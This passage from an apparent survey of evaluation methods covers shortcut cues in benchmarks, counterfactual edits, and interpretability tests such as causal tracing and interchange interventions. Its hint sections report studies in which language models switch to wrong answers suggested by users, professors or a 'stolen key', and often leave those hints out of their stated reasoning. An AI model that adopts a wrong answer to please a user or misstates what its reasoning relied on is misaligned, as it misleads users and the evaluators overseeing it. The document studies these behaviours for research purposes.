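A model may answer a blind question from general knowledge or from patterns specific to the benchmark. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by splitting a benchmark's questions into five parts, training the text-only model Qwen2-7B on four of them and scoring it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had scored every part, then compared the result with the model's score before the training.

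| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The large gains on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench came from patterns in the questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 questions that mention one. On MMMU, a collection of academic questions, training on the other questions didn't help. But GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, so it was probably using what it had learned in pretraining.

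Asadi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark contains textual cues, but much weaker evidence that the leading models use them, because the text-only model had the advantage of training on 573,000 questions from the same source.

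*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from spatial questions and found that many of the remaining right answers came from models that gave the same answer every time, which happened to be a common one. An evaluator should therefore compare a blind score with both random guessing and the best constant answer.

Luck matters most when the evaluator classifies individual questions. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without the images passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four on all three. One question was which side of a player a puck had passed. The model got it right without the image and wrong on all three attempts with it. The overall gain from images therefore combines questions the model answered better with the image and questions it answered worse. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI judges,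 recommends reporting such losses as well as the gains.

Asadi and colleagues' method for cleaning a benchmark doesn't allow for luck. It discards every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 74 to 77% of the questions in each benchmark. But if three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right on

1 − 0.75³ = 58%

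of the questions, and with five options the figure is 49%. The filter would therefore discard about half of a benchmark whose text gave nothing away. Several blind attempts per question would show which answers a model can produce reliably.

Evaluators can withhold other parts of the input too. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) gives models the full question, the image and options, the text and options, or the options alone. *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) removed the question text from a task where systems must find the document that answers a question about an image. Leading systems did about as well with the image alone, because the image always showed the main subject of the right document.

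Even tests of whether a model notices that a question is unanswerable can contain such cues. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found that in one such test, the question text separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 1. The test's designers had made the unanswerable questions by removing options or using standard templates.

### A model need not take an available shortcut

The main objection to partial-input tests is that they show what a model could do with part of the input, while the evaluator wants to know what it does with all of it. A model that can answer from part of the input may still use the rest when it is available. The objection is stronger for a partial-input baseline, because the baseline is a different model from the one being evaluated.

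Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, ignores the premise when the hypothesis alone could give away the label. They chose examples that a simpler model had answered correctly, usually from the hypothesis alone. Then they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl walked an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carried her through the Sahara. A model that used only the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction".

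RoBERTa averaged 73% on 300 rewritten SNLI examples, so it usually used the premise. A model that only counts words and short phrases scored 16%. On 300 examples from a related task, RoBERTa scored about 75%.

Srikanth and Rudinger report that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but in their own results RoBERTa was right only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. With 50 examples, the 95% Wilson interval is 29% to 56%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap from 70%. Accuracy was 90% when the label changed from contradiction to entailment. The "but they don't" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, at least for some kinds of example. RoBERTa also scored 91% on ordinary SNLI examples, though the rewritten ones may have been harder.

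Elazar and colleagues automated the test and applied it to ten datasets. They replaced each premise with one from another example chosen at random, which almost always makes the right label neutral. They then counted how often a model changed its answer on examples it had not originally labeled neutral. How much the models relied on one part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 changed its answers less often, even though its accuracy on the ordinary test rose.

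One reason to replace the premise with a random one, instead of deleting it, is that a model trained on pairs of sentences has never been given one alone. If its answer stays the same after a deletion, the model may have been ignoring the premise, or it may be reacting to the unusual input. Blind tests of multimodal models have the same problem, since removing the image may itself change how the model behaves. But a random premise usually shares no subject with the hypothesis, so a model could pass the test by checking for shared words rather than how the sentences relate.

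It is also unsafe to infer that a test is free of shortcuts because models fail when given only part of each input. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. When the premise contained code word A, hypothesis word B meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. Each code word appeared equally often with all three labels, so neither word alone helped predict the label. A model given both words could identify the label without understanding either sentence.

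They found a similar effect in the real SNLI data. Giving the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. For example, it learned that "camera" in the premise and crying in the hypothesis usually meant contradiction, because people in captions tend to smile at cameras. Neither word indicates contradiction alone, so a hypothesis-only test can't detect the cue.

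Testing a model blind without first training it on similar questions can also miss a shortcut, as Brown and colleagues' results show. Before the extra training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, both close to guessing. Training on the other questions raised these scores by 13.6 and 5.4 points. Without that training, the two benchmarks would have looked equally free of shortcuts.

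### Links in the training data

Withholding part of the input works less well when the shortcut relies on a name that the intended mechanism also needs. Suppose a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended mechanism retrieves her birth year, 1984, and then that year's host, the United States. But many documents mention both Johansson and the United States, so a model could produce the right answer from that association without retrieving the year.

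Sohee Yang and colleagues built a dataset called SOCRATES in 2024 to test whether language models can combine two facts without this shortcut. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. The researchers filtered the questions in three ways:

1. They removed questions whose first entity (here, Johansson) and answer appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. This is called *co-occurrence filtering*.
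2. They removed questions that the model could still answer from a prompt with essential information stripped out. This catches answers that are easy to guess because they are common.
3. They scored a model only on questions whose two component facts it knew, so that ignorance of a fact didn't count as a failure to combine facts.

About 85% of the questions in an earlier two-step dataset could be answered with a shortcut. Testing models without filtering out such questions overstated their ability about threefold. Comparing scores on filtered and unfiltered sets isolates the effect of shortcuts only if both sets contain the same mix of questions, and in SOCRATES the mix strongly affects the scores.

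| Linking fact | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Country | 84.5% |
| Year | 5.7% |
| All types | 7.6% |

Year questions make up 6,975 of the 7,232 cases, or 96%, so the overall score is almost the same as the score on years. If GPT-4o had been scored on every case, it would have needed to average about 59% on the other 257 to score 7.6% overall. The actual proportions differ somewhat because the researchers scored only questions whose facts the model knew. GPT-4o usually combined facts in this way when the linking fact was a country, but an average of 7.6% would lead a reader to believe it almost never did. This split isn't evidence of a shortcut.

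Like partial-input tests, co-occurrence filtering can show that a shortcut is available, for example because a document mentions both Johansson and the United States, but it can't prove that the model learned or used it. Finding no such document doesn't guarantee that the shortcut is unavailable either. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data, so the 4.8 billion documents are only a stand-in, and a search for exact names can miss nicknames and translations.

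Researchers can avoid the search by teaching a model invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Without writing out the steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Success is convincing evidence that a model combined the facts, because no earlier document could have linked the question to the answer. Failure is harder to interpret, since models may store facts learned in brief extra training differently from facts learned in pretraining.

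### Two-step questions in newer models

The SOCRATES scores are for models from 2024, and newer ones are much better at combining facts without written reasoning. The undated post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested this with new questions, such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" The author chose facts with little connection to one another and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

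| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the author added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. This filler adds no useful information but lets a model do more computation before it answers. Without the filler, Claude Opus 4 scored 17% on two-step questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46%. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning, so the author had to force an immediate answer. The author estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated its score.

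The type of fact still mattered. On a subset of better-known facts, Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. The subset left out award winners, and the author suspects that Gemini is unusually good at recalling them.

GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, also undated, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, running each at least 20 times. Four of the prompts were versions of one question. To answer it, a model had to work out which inventor a certain airport is named after, count the letters in that person's last name, and give the element with that atomic number. Each version identified the airport less directly than the last.

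| How the prompt identified the city with the airport | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Surnames have a limited range of lengths, so a model could sometimes guess the element from the end of the question. But all four prompts have the same ending and answer, so such guesses should succeed about equally often on each. Astra fell from 100% to 20%, which suggests that it used the earlier steps. Its 20% on the longest version could still come mostly from guessing, and testing it on a prompt without the earlier steps would help to check this.

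Neither post used SOCRATES or searched for documents that mention both the first entity and the answer. Their scores therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 7.6%, and some of the right answers may come from shortcuts. Still, many of the Astra test's questions were written from scratch, and a document is unlikely to link Einstein's birthplace to the number of letters in an airport's name.

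### What filtering leaves behind

Discarding every question that a shortcut could answer can leave an unrepresentative test. A person often appears in the same documents as a country and other things connected with that country, but is less likely to appear with an event from their birth year. This probably helps explain why SOCRATES consists almost entirely of year questions. A model's overall score on SOCRATES therefore measures its performance on the questions left after filtering, not on two-step questions in general.

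Brown and colleagues measured a similar change in the mix of questions when they removed 54% of VSI-Bench with handwritten filters. The filters discarded 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. To check that the filtering had worked, they compared it with removing the same number of questions at random. For a video model trained on similar questions, the filters widened the gap between its scores with and without the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4. Because the mix had changed, the researchers released the filtered set as a separate benchmark instead of a replacement.

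Removing the questions that a model answers correctly without the images distorts that model's score further. After Asadi and colleagues cleaned MicroVQA this way, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the images, so a model that ignored the images and always repeated those answers would score zero. GPT-5.1's low score may therefore reflect some reliance on the text, but the remaining questions may also be harder. There are only 240 of them, and the 95% Wilson interval (11% to 21%) just includes 20%.

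Labeling the questions that a shortcut could answer is usually better than deleting them. With labels, the evaluator can report scores for these questions and the rest separately, compare models within each group, and weight the groups by how common they are in actual use.

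## Changing the cue while keeping the rest of the input fixed

Labels like these show which mechanisms a model could use to answer a question. To find out what its answer depends on, an evaluator can change only the cue and see whether the answer changes. The original and changed inputs form a *counterfactual pair*. Both contain everything the intended mechanism needs, unlike the input in a test that withholds the picture or the premise.

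The share of answers that change when only the cue changes is the model's reliance on the cue. Evaluators should calculate it separately for each regime, because an average can hide differences between regimes. In the constructed test, for example, model 1's reliance is zero in regime A and 100% in regime B.

Pairs also make better use of a small test set. Only 30 inputs in B are cue-conflicting, but reversing the cue lets us use all 300 to test reliance. If every answer changes, the 95% Wilson interval for reliance is 98.7% to 100%. The method also works when the original test set has no cue-conflicting inputs, as with the stars and moons.

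Reliance can be much larger than the drop in accuracy. If reversing the cue on 100 inputs turns 20 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, accuracy falls by only 5 points, but reliance is 35%.

### Building the pairs

1. Write an edit that changes the cue but not the right answer. Reversing the cue is usually better than deleting it, because a deletion can leave an input unlike anything the model has seen.
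2. Write a *control edit* that alters the input in the same way but leaves the cue pointing to the same answer.
3. Draw inputs from every suspected regime. Sort them by a property chosen beforehand, such as image quality or how consistently the model answers without the cue.
4. Ask people who haven't seen the originals to answer the edited inputs. Discard pairs whose right answer has changed or become unclear, and count the discards in each regime.
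5. Run the model on the original, the edit and the control, several times each if its answers vary.
6. For each regime, report the number of pairs and the share of answers that changed under the edit and under the control.

If 34% of answers change under the edit and 4% under the control, the cue accounts for roughly 30%.

Step 4 can remove a large part of the sample. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), about 90% of computer-generated counterfactual images passed inspection when the edit changed a shape, but only 36% (110 of 302) passed when it changed the number of objects. If most of the discarded pairs come from one regime, the remaining pairs may not represent it.

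A model that gives the same answer to everything has a reliance of zero, so evaluators also need pairs in which the answer should change. Such tests are usually called *contrast sets*, a name introduced by Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set contains slightly altered versions of a test input, typically with a different right answer. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises, described earlier, work the same way.

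### Word overlap in language inference

HANS is the best-known test of this kind for language inference. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs, judged entailment by word overlap. Among the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, 2,158 were labeled entailment and 261 were not. Those 261 pairs are 0.07% of the data, so on a test set with the same mix, failing every such pair would barely lower a model's score.

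HANS contains 30,000 pairs built from 30 templates. Each pair tests one of three overlap rules, and the rule gives the correct label for only half of the pairs. The table shows the accuracy on HANS of BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI. Guessing would score 50% on HANS because it has only two labels.

| What the premise contains | Example that breaks the rule | Overlap points to the right label | Overlap points to the wrong label |
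|---|---|---|---|
| All the hypothesis's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis as an unbroken run of words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis as a complete clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

People did not find the cue-conflicting pairs harder than the others. Crowd workers scored 75% when the right answer was entailment and 77% when it wasn't, and three linguists averaged 97% overall. McCoy and colleagues also used only plausible sentences, and only verbs that appeared in the training data at least 50 times in each construction needed.

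The averages in the last column still combine different behaviours. Among the pairs averaged in the first 16%, BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, but 39% when the premise joined two nouns with "and".

HANS keeps the overlap and varies the right answer, so it does not directly measure reliance on overlap. A model that answered "entailment" to any short, simple pair would get the same scores as one that relied on overlap. In an earlier test, Naik and colleagues edited the cue by adding "and true is true" to each hypothesis. This lowers the overlap without changing the right label, but it also makes the sentence odd.

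### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a more direct test for photographs. They cut out objects from ImageNet pictures in nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and pasted each onto the background of another picture. In one version the new background came from a picture of the same class, and in another from a random class. The same-class version is a control edit, since it has the same rough edges and other traces of pasting as the random-class version.

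The table compares two copies of the ResNet-50 network, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other on only the nine classes.

| Training images | Original pictures | Same-class background | Random background | Gap due to the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The second network depends on the background more than twice as much as the first, but without the same-class control they would look equally dependent. When random backgrounds replace the original ones, accuracy falls by 19.9 points for one network and 20.7 for the other. Most of the first network's drop also occurs with same-class backgrounds, so the pasting probably caused that part.

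Xiao and colleagues also report that ordinary classifiers needed the background for about 35% of individual images. They counted an image if the model classified the original correctly but failed with a random background. The count doesn't separate out errors caused by the pasting itself, so 35% is probably too high. It also groups images by the model's own answers, which gives an evaluator no way to recognise such images in new data.

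In the same study, 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made the model name the background's class instead of the object's. The typical risk is much lower, because this figure takes the worst result for each object over many backgrounds. Even the most misleading insect background fooled a model on only 52% of non-insect objects.

### Hints in questions

A hint is the easiest cue to edit because an evaluator can add or delete one line and leave the rest of the input unchanged. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model changed its answer to that option.

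The average rate ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. The published counts give rates of 54% for hints that claimed the answer came from a stolen key, 47% for hints that the grading program expected it, and 34% for hints that a professor favored it. Reordering the options to put the wrong one first moved the answer to it in only 3% of cases, so chance changes probably explain little of the higher rates.

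Even when a model's reasoning is available, it is still necessary to run the input both with and without the cue, because models often don't mention a cue that changed their answer. In a study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time when it changed the answer. The models Young tested did so 69.7% of the time, but the hints in that study were more explicit.

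An average over all questions doesn't show whether a model follows hints mainly when it can't find the answer itself. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) split the results by whether the model answered correctly without a hint. They used about 3,000 questions from mathematics and other subjects, and presented a wrong answer as the view of either the user or a Stanford professor. The table shows how often four of the six models gave the suggested answer after reasoning in words.

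| Model | User's view, first answer right | User's view, first answer wrong | Professor's view, first answer right | Professor's view, first answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.3% | 7.0% | 11.6% | 26.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.2% | 45.3% | 25.1% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.1% | 34.9% | 18.4% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.9% | 26.5% | 44.2% | 35.8% |

The researchers say the rate was consistently higher when the first answer was wrong. That holds for 23 of their 24 comparisons, which include answers without reasoning. The exception is GPT-3.5 with the professor's view.

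Accuracy would miss much of this reliance. The suggested answer always differed from the model's first answer, so following it on a question the model had got wrong only replaced one wrong answer with another. Suppose o3-mini had been right on 80% of the questions. It would then have switched to the answer the professor suggested on 0.8 × 11.6% + 0.2 × 26.8% = 14.6% of them, but its accuracy would have fallen by only 9.3 points.

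One right answer is weak evidence that a model can solve a multiple-choice question, because it may have guessed. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that the model still answers correctly after the options change places.

In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrong hints on problems without answer options. They conclude that such hints do the most harm on the datasets where a model is weakest, but their figures don't show this consistently.

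| Dataset | GPT-4o without a hint | Change with wrong hints | Gemini without a hint | Change with wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 17.5% | −2.7 points | 68.5% | −8.7 points |
| UniADILR (logic) | 34.4% | about 0 | 41.3% | −6.8 points |
| GSM-Hard (school mathematics) | 67.7% | −9.5 points | 68.0% | −23.1 points |
| MATH-500 (advanced mathematics) | 78.6% | +1.0 point | 92.5% | −5.4 points |

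Both models lost the most accuracy on GSM-Hard, although neither scored lowest there. A model that starts at 17.5% also has little accuracy to lose. The Gemini results on AIME are particularly uncertain because the scores exclude answers in the wrong format. Only 35% of Gemini's answers were in the right format when a professor stated the wrong result outright, compared with 73% without a hint.

### Firm and uncertain answers

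*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) offers a simple way to understand why models follow hints more on some questions. It measures the model's initial lead for its own answer over the suggested one:

gap = log( P(own answer) / P(suggested answer) )

The *push* is how much the suggestion reduces this gap. The suggested answer can overtake the model's own only if the push is larger than the initial gap.

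In a hypothetical example, a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested answer 5%, a gap of 2.9 in log probability. A push of 2 toward the suggested answer leaves the model's answer unchanged. On a second question, the probabilities are 50% and 30%, so the gap is 0.5 and the same push changes the answer. Reliance would be 0 on questions like the first and 1 on questions like the second, even though the suggestion pushes equally on both. Evaluators should therefore report the push as well where a model's probabilities are available. Where they aren't, evaluators can draw several answers at random for each question. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that always taking the most likely answer can hide the effect entirely.

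The most detailed measurements by certainty come from Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They asked 11 leading models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories, 21 times per story. They then replayed one of the model's answers, added a line in which the user was fairly confident of the opposite verdict, and asked again. The control was the same conversation without that line. To measure how uncertain a model was about a story, they used

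u = 1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the share of the 21 answers that gave one of the two verdicts. This is 0 if all the answers agree and close to 1 if they split almost evenly.

Across ten of the models, the user's opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on uncertain stories (u of at least 0.35) than on stories where all 21 answers had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect averaged 25.5 points overall, 17.5 on stories where its answers had been unanimous, and 91.7 on its ten uncertain stories. Those ten stories contribute only 10/240 × 91.7 = 3.8 points to the overall average, so the large effect on them is hard to see in it. But sorting by certainty did not produce a clean split like model 1's. For the three models that the opinion affected most, about half of the total effect came from stories with unanimous answers. The opinion had no effect on Claude Opus 5 at any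 level of certainty.

A changed answer doesn't always mean the model followed the cue. Huang and Zhang found that a user's disagreement on arithmetic problems led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to abandon wrong answers far more often than right ones, mostly in replies where it redid the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, mostly without any visible calculation. If every changed answer counts as reliance, both models relied on the user's disagreement, but only Haiku's behavior looks like a shortcut. When a question has a right answer, evaluators should count changes towards it separately from changes away from it.

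### Unnatural edits and unknown cues

Edited inputs can look unnatural, and a model may react to that instead of the cue. Control edits remove much of this problem, as the same-class backgrounds did. For text, *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) compared hints that restated the roles in a question about a picture with hints that swapped them. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 0.7 points with the restated roles and 5.7 points with the swapped roles, compared with no hint, so adding text alone explains little of the harm.

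A control can't correct for editing that changes which mechanism the model uses. Rough edges left by editing may make an object harder to recognise, and the model may then rely on the background more than it would in an intact photograph. Both the edited image and its control would have those edges, so the difference between their results could overstate how much the model relies on the background in ordinary photographs.

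Natural pairs avoid this problem. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) pairs each medical image with a real one that looks similar but has a different correct answer. The paired images differ in many ways, so they can show that a model missed the important difference but not which cue it followed. They are more useful for checking results from edited images than for replacing them. Another option is to leave the input unchanged and alter the model's internal activity.

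An edit may also change more than the cue. Xiao and colleagues found that when an object is removed, the size of the hole can hint at what the object was. A network trained on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on pictures with the object removed, compared with 11% for guessing. They avoided filling the holes with a neural network because it might, for example, put an insect in a gap in a flower. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) shows a map of the detected changes beside each edited image, which helps a reviewer spot accidental changes.

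Changing the cue in several ways also helps show whether a result comes from one particular edit. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds. If a model's answers change in the same way on all three, the colour of the background is unlikely to be the reason. But all three versions use the same cut-outs, so any fault in the cutting affects all of them.

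A model's reliance on a hint often depends on how the hint is worded, so testing one wording isn't enough to measure reliance on hints in general. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 factual questions. Presenting a wrong answer as something "we think" lowered accuracy by 29 points, while the next most harmful wording lowered it by 16. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed hints designed to appeal to their tendency to please the user 45.5% of the time, but followed a claimed majority only 9.1% of the time. Huang and Zhang compared how models ranked when a user stated the opposite verdict with how they ranked when the user merely questioned the answer, and found almost no correlation.

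These methods can only edit cues that someone has already thought of. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for candidate cues automatically, including combinations of features from the premise and the hypothesis. On the HANS pairs where simple word overlap points to the wrong label, a BERT model with ordinary training scored 9.5%. Training it to discount the cues the search found raised this to 54.3%, though the result varied widely between runs and is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The search evidently found something relevant, but the remaining errors could come from cues it missed or from training that didn't fully remove the model's reliance on the ones it found.

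## Checking inside the model which mechanism produced the answer

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a network by changing its internal activity instead of its input. This avoids unnatural inputs and can show which parts of the network an answer depended on. Averages can still hide differences, because researchers often explain a behaviour by averaging over many examples, which may not all involve the same mechanism.

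### Four ways to complete a fact

Suppose a language model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". It may have memorised the fact, or it may have gone by her Swedish-sounding name. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed a method called PRISM to collect clear examples of each case. It applies three criteria:

1. *Is the model completing a fact?* The prompt must give a subject and a relation, and the predicted word must be of the right kind, such as a place after "was born in". Other completions count as generic text.
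2. *Is the model confident?* The researchers word each prompt in several ways. A prediction counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings, and as guesswork if it appears for only one.
3. *Could a heuristic explain the answer?* One filter checks whether the answer repeats part of the subject's name. Another asks the model where the name is common, and a third replaces the subject with a word like "He" or "It" to see whether the same answer still comes up.

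To get examples of heuristic recall, the researchers used invented subjects, about which the model can't have memorised anything. GPT-2 XL, for example, predicted that the fictional Hirashima Hideyoshi was a citizen of Japan. They counted a completion as exact recall if it was confident and correct, triggered no filter, and concerned a subject with a popularity score of at least 1,000, which they calculated from Wikipedia page views.

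They then examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL that Meng and colleagues had used in 2022 to find where the model stores facts.

| Completions | Number |
|---|---|
| Heuristic possible, popular subject | 338 |
| Heuristic possible, obscure subject | 172 |
| No heuristic found, obscure subject | 193 |
| No heuristic found, popular subject | 478 |
| No popularity score | 28 |

In total, 510 completions may have relied on a heuristic, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. Only 478, or 40%, looked like exact recall, and some of those may have been guesses, because the dataset has only one wording per fact.

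The model may not have used a heuristic in all 510 cases. The name filter flagged 175 of the 205 completions it could check. Many people come from the country their name suggests, so a model that had memorised Lindgren's birthplace could trigger the filter too. The filters also miss some heuristics, since GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented subjects that no filter could explain.

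### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues had located the facts with *causal tracing*, which takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model normally and save its internal states.
2. Add random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually makes the original answer less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one internal state to its saved value.

Saynova and colleagues measured how much of the lost probability each state brought back:

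share restored = (P restored − P noisy) / (P normal − P noisy)

If the answer's probability is 60% normally, 10% with noise and 35% after restoring a state, that state restores half of the loss.

Meng and colleagues found a strong effect in the middle layers at the subject's last token, and concluded that these layers recall facts. Saynova and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 completions of each type. In a separate experiment, they blocked the final token's attention to the subject so it couldn't use information stored there.

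| Type of completion | Where restoring a state helped most | Probability lost without attention to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle layers, last token of the subject | About 80% |
| Heuristic recall | No position stood out | Almost none |
| Guesswork | Late layers, last token of the prompt | About 40% |
| Generic text | Late layers, last token of the prompt | About 7% |

When the researchers mixed exact recall, heuristic recall and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the average again peaked in the middle layers at the subject's last token. Someone who saw only this average would conclude that the model recalls facts there, although two thirds of the completions did not show that pattern. A mixture can therefore produce the same result, but the researchers don't treat this as proof that Meng and colleagues had studied one.

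Some of the difference in this comparison may also reflect how familiar the names are, because the heuristic examples concern invented names and the exact-recall examples concern popular subjects. The model's confidence mattered too, since the last token had a larger effect when the researchers chose low-probability completions.

A small classifier identified a completion's type from its tracing results with 73 to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. This is a promising way to sort inputs by mechanism, but an evaluator would first need to rule out the same confound by checking that the classifier doesn't merely recognise unfamiliar names.

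### Interchange interventions

Causal tracing shows where important information is, but not what the network computes with it. *Causal abstraction* tests a specific hypothesis about the computation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that the network first calculates x + y, stores the result in some internal state, and then adds z.

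An *interchange intervention* tests this by running the network on one input with an internal state taken from another:

1. Run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the state that supposedly holds x + y, which would be 9.
2. Run it on 1, 2, 3, but replace that state with the saved one.
3. Compare the output with the hypothesis, which predicts 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 6 would mean the swap had no effect, so the network doesn't use that state in the way the hypothesis predicts. An output of 15 would suggest the state already carries the whole sum. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that produce the output the hypothesis predicts.

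Some swaps are too easy to pass. If x + y is the same in both inputs, the hypothesis predicts that the answer won't change, but swapping an irrelevant state wouldn't change it either. Evaluators should therefore report separate results for swaps that the hypothesis predicts will change the answer.

Interchange interventions provide stronger evidence than a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from an internal state, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then looked inside it for the relation between the two sentences' noun phrases. Probes could read this relation from nearly every location tested, but interchange interventions showed that only a few of these locations affected the answer in the expected way.

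### What a score of 70% means

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether a hypothesis that passes 70% of swaps is roughly right on every input, or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others.

Two hypothetical networks each have 1,000 possible inputs. In network 1, every swap has a 70% chance of passing, whichever inputs it involves. In network 2, the hypothesis is exactly right on 837 inputs, and every swap involving any of the other 163 fails. Since 0.837² is about 0.70, both networks score about 70%.

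The individual swaps distinguish the two networks. In network 2, every swap passes in both directions within a set of 837 inputs, while the largest such set in network 1 would usually contain only about 15. Geiger and colleagues looked for such sets in BERT by testing all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. Their criterion is very strict because two inputs can't belong to the same set if a single swap between them fails.

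The example also shows that interchange intervention accuracy differs from the share of inputs on which the hypothesis is right. Model 1, from the constructed test, uses the intended mechanism on 70% of its inputs. If a swap passes only when both inputs come from that 70%, a correct hypothesis about the intended mechanism would score 0.7², or 49%. But model 1 answers only yes or no, so other swaps can pass by coincidence. If half of them do, the score rises to about 75%.

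### Assigning inputs to different algorithms

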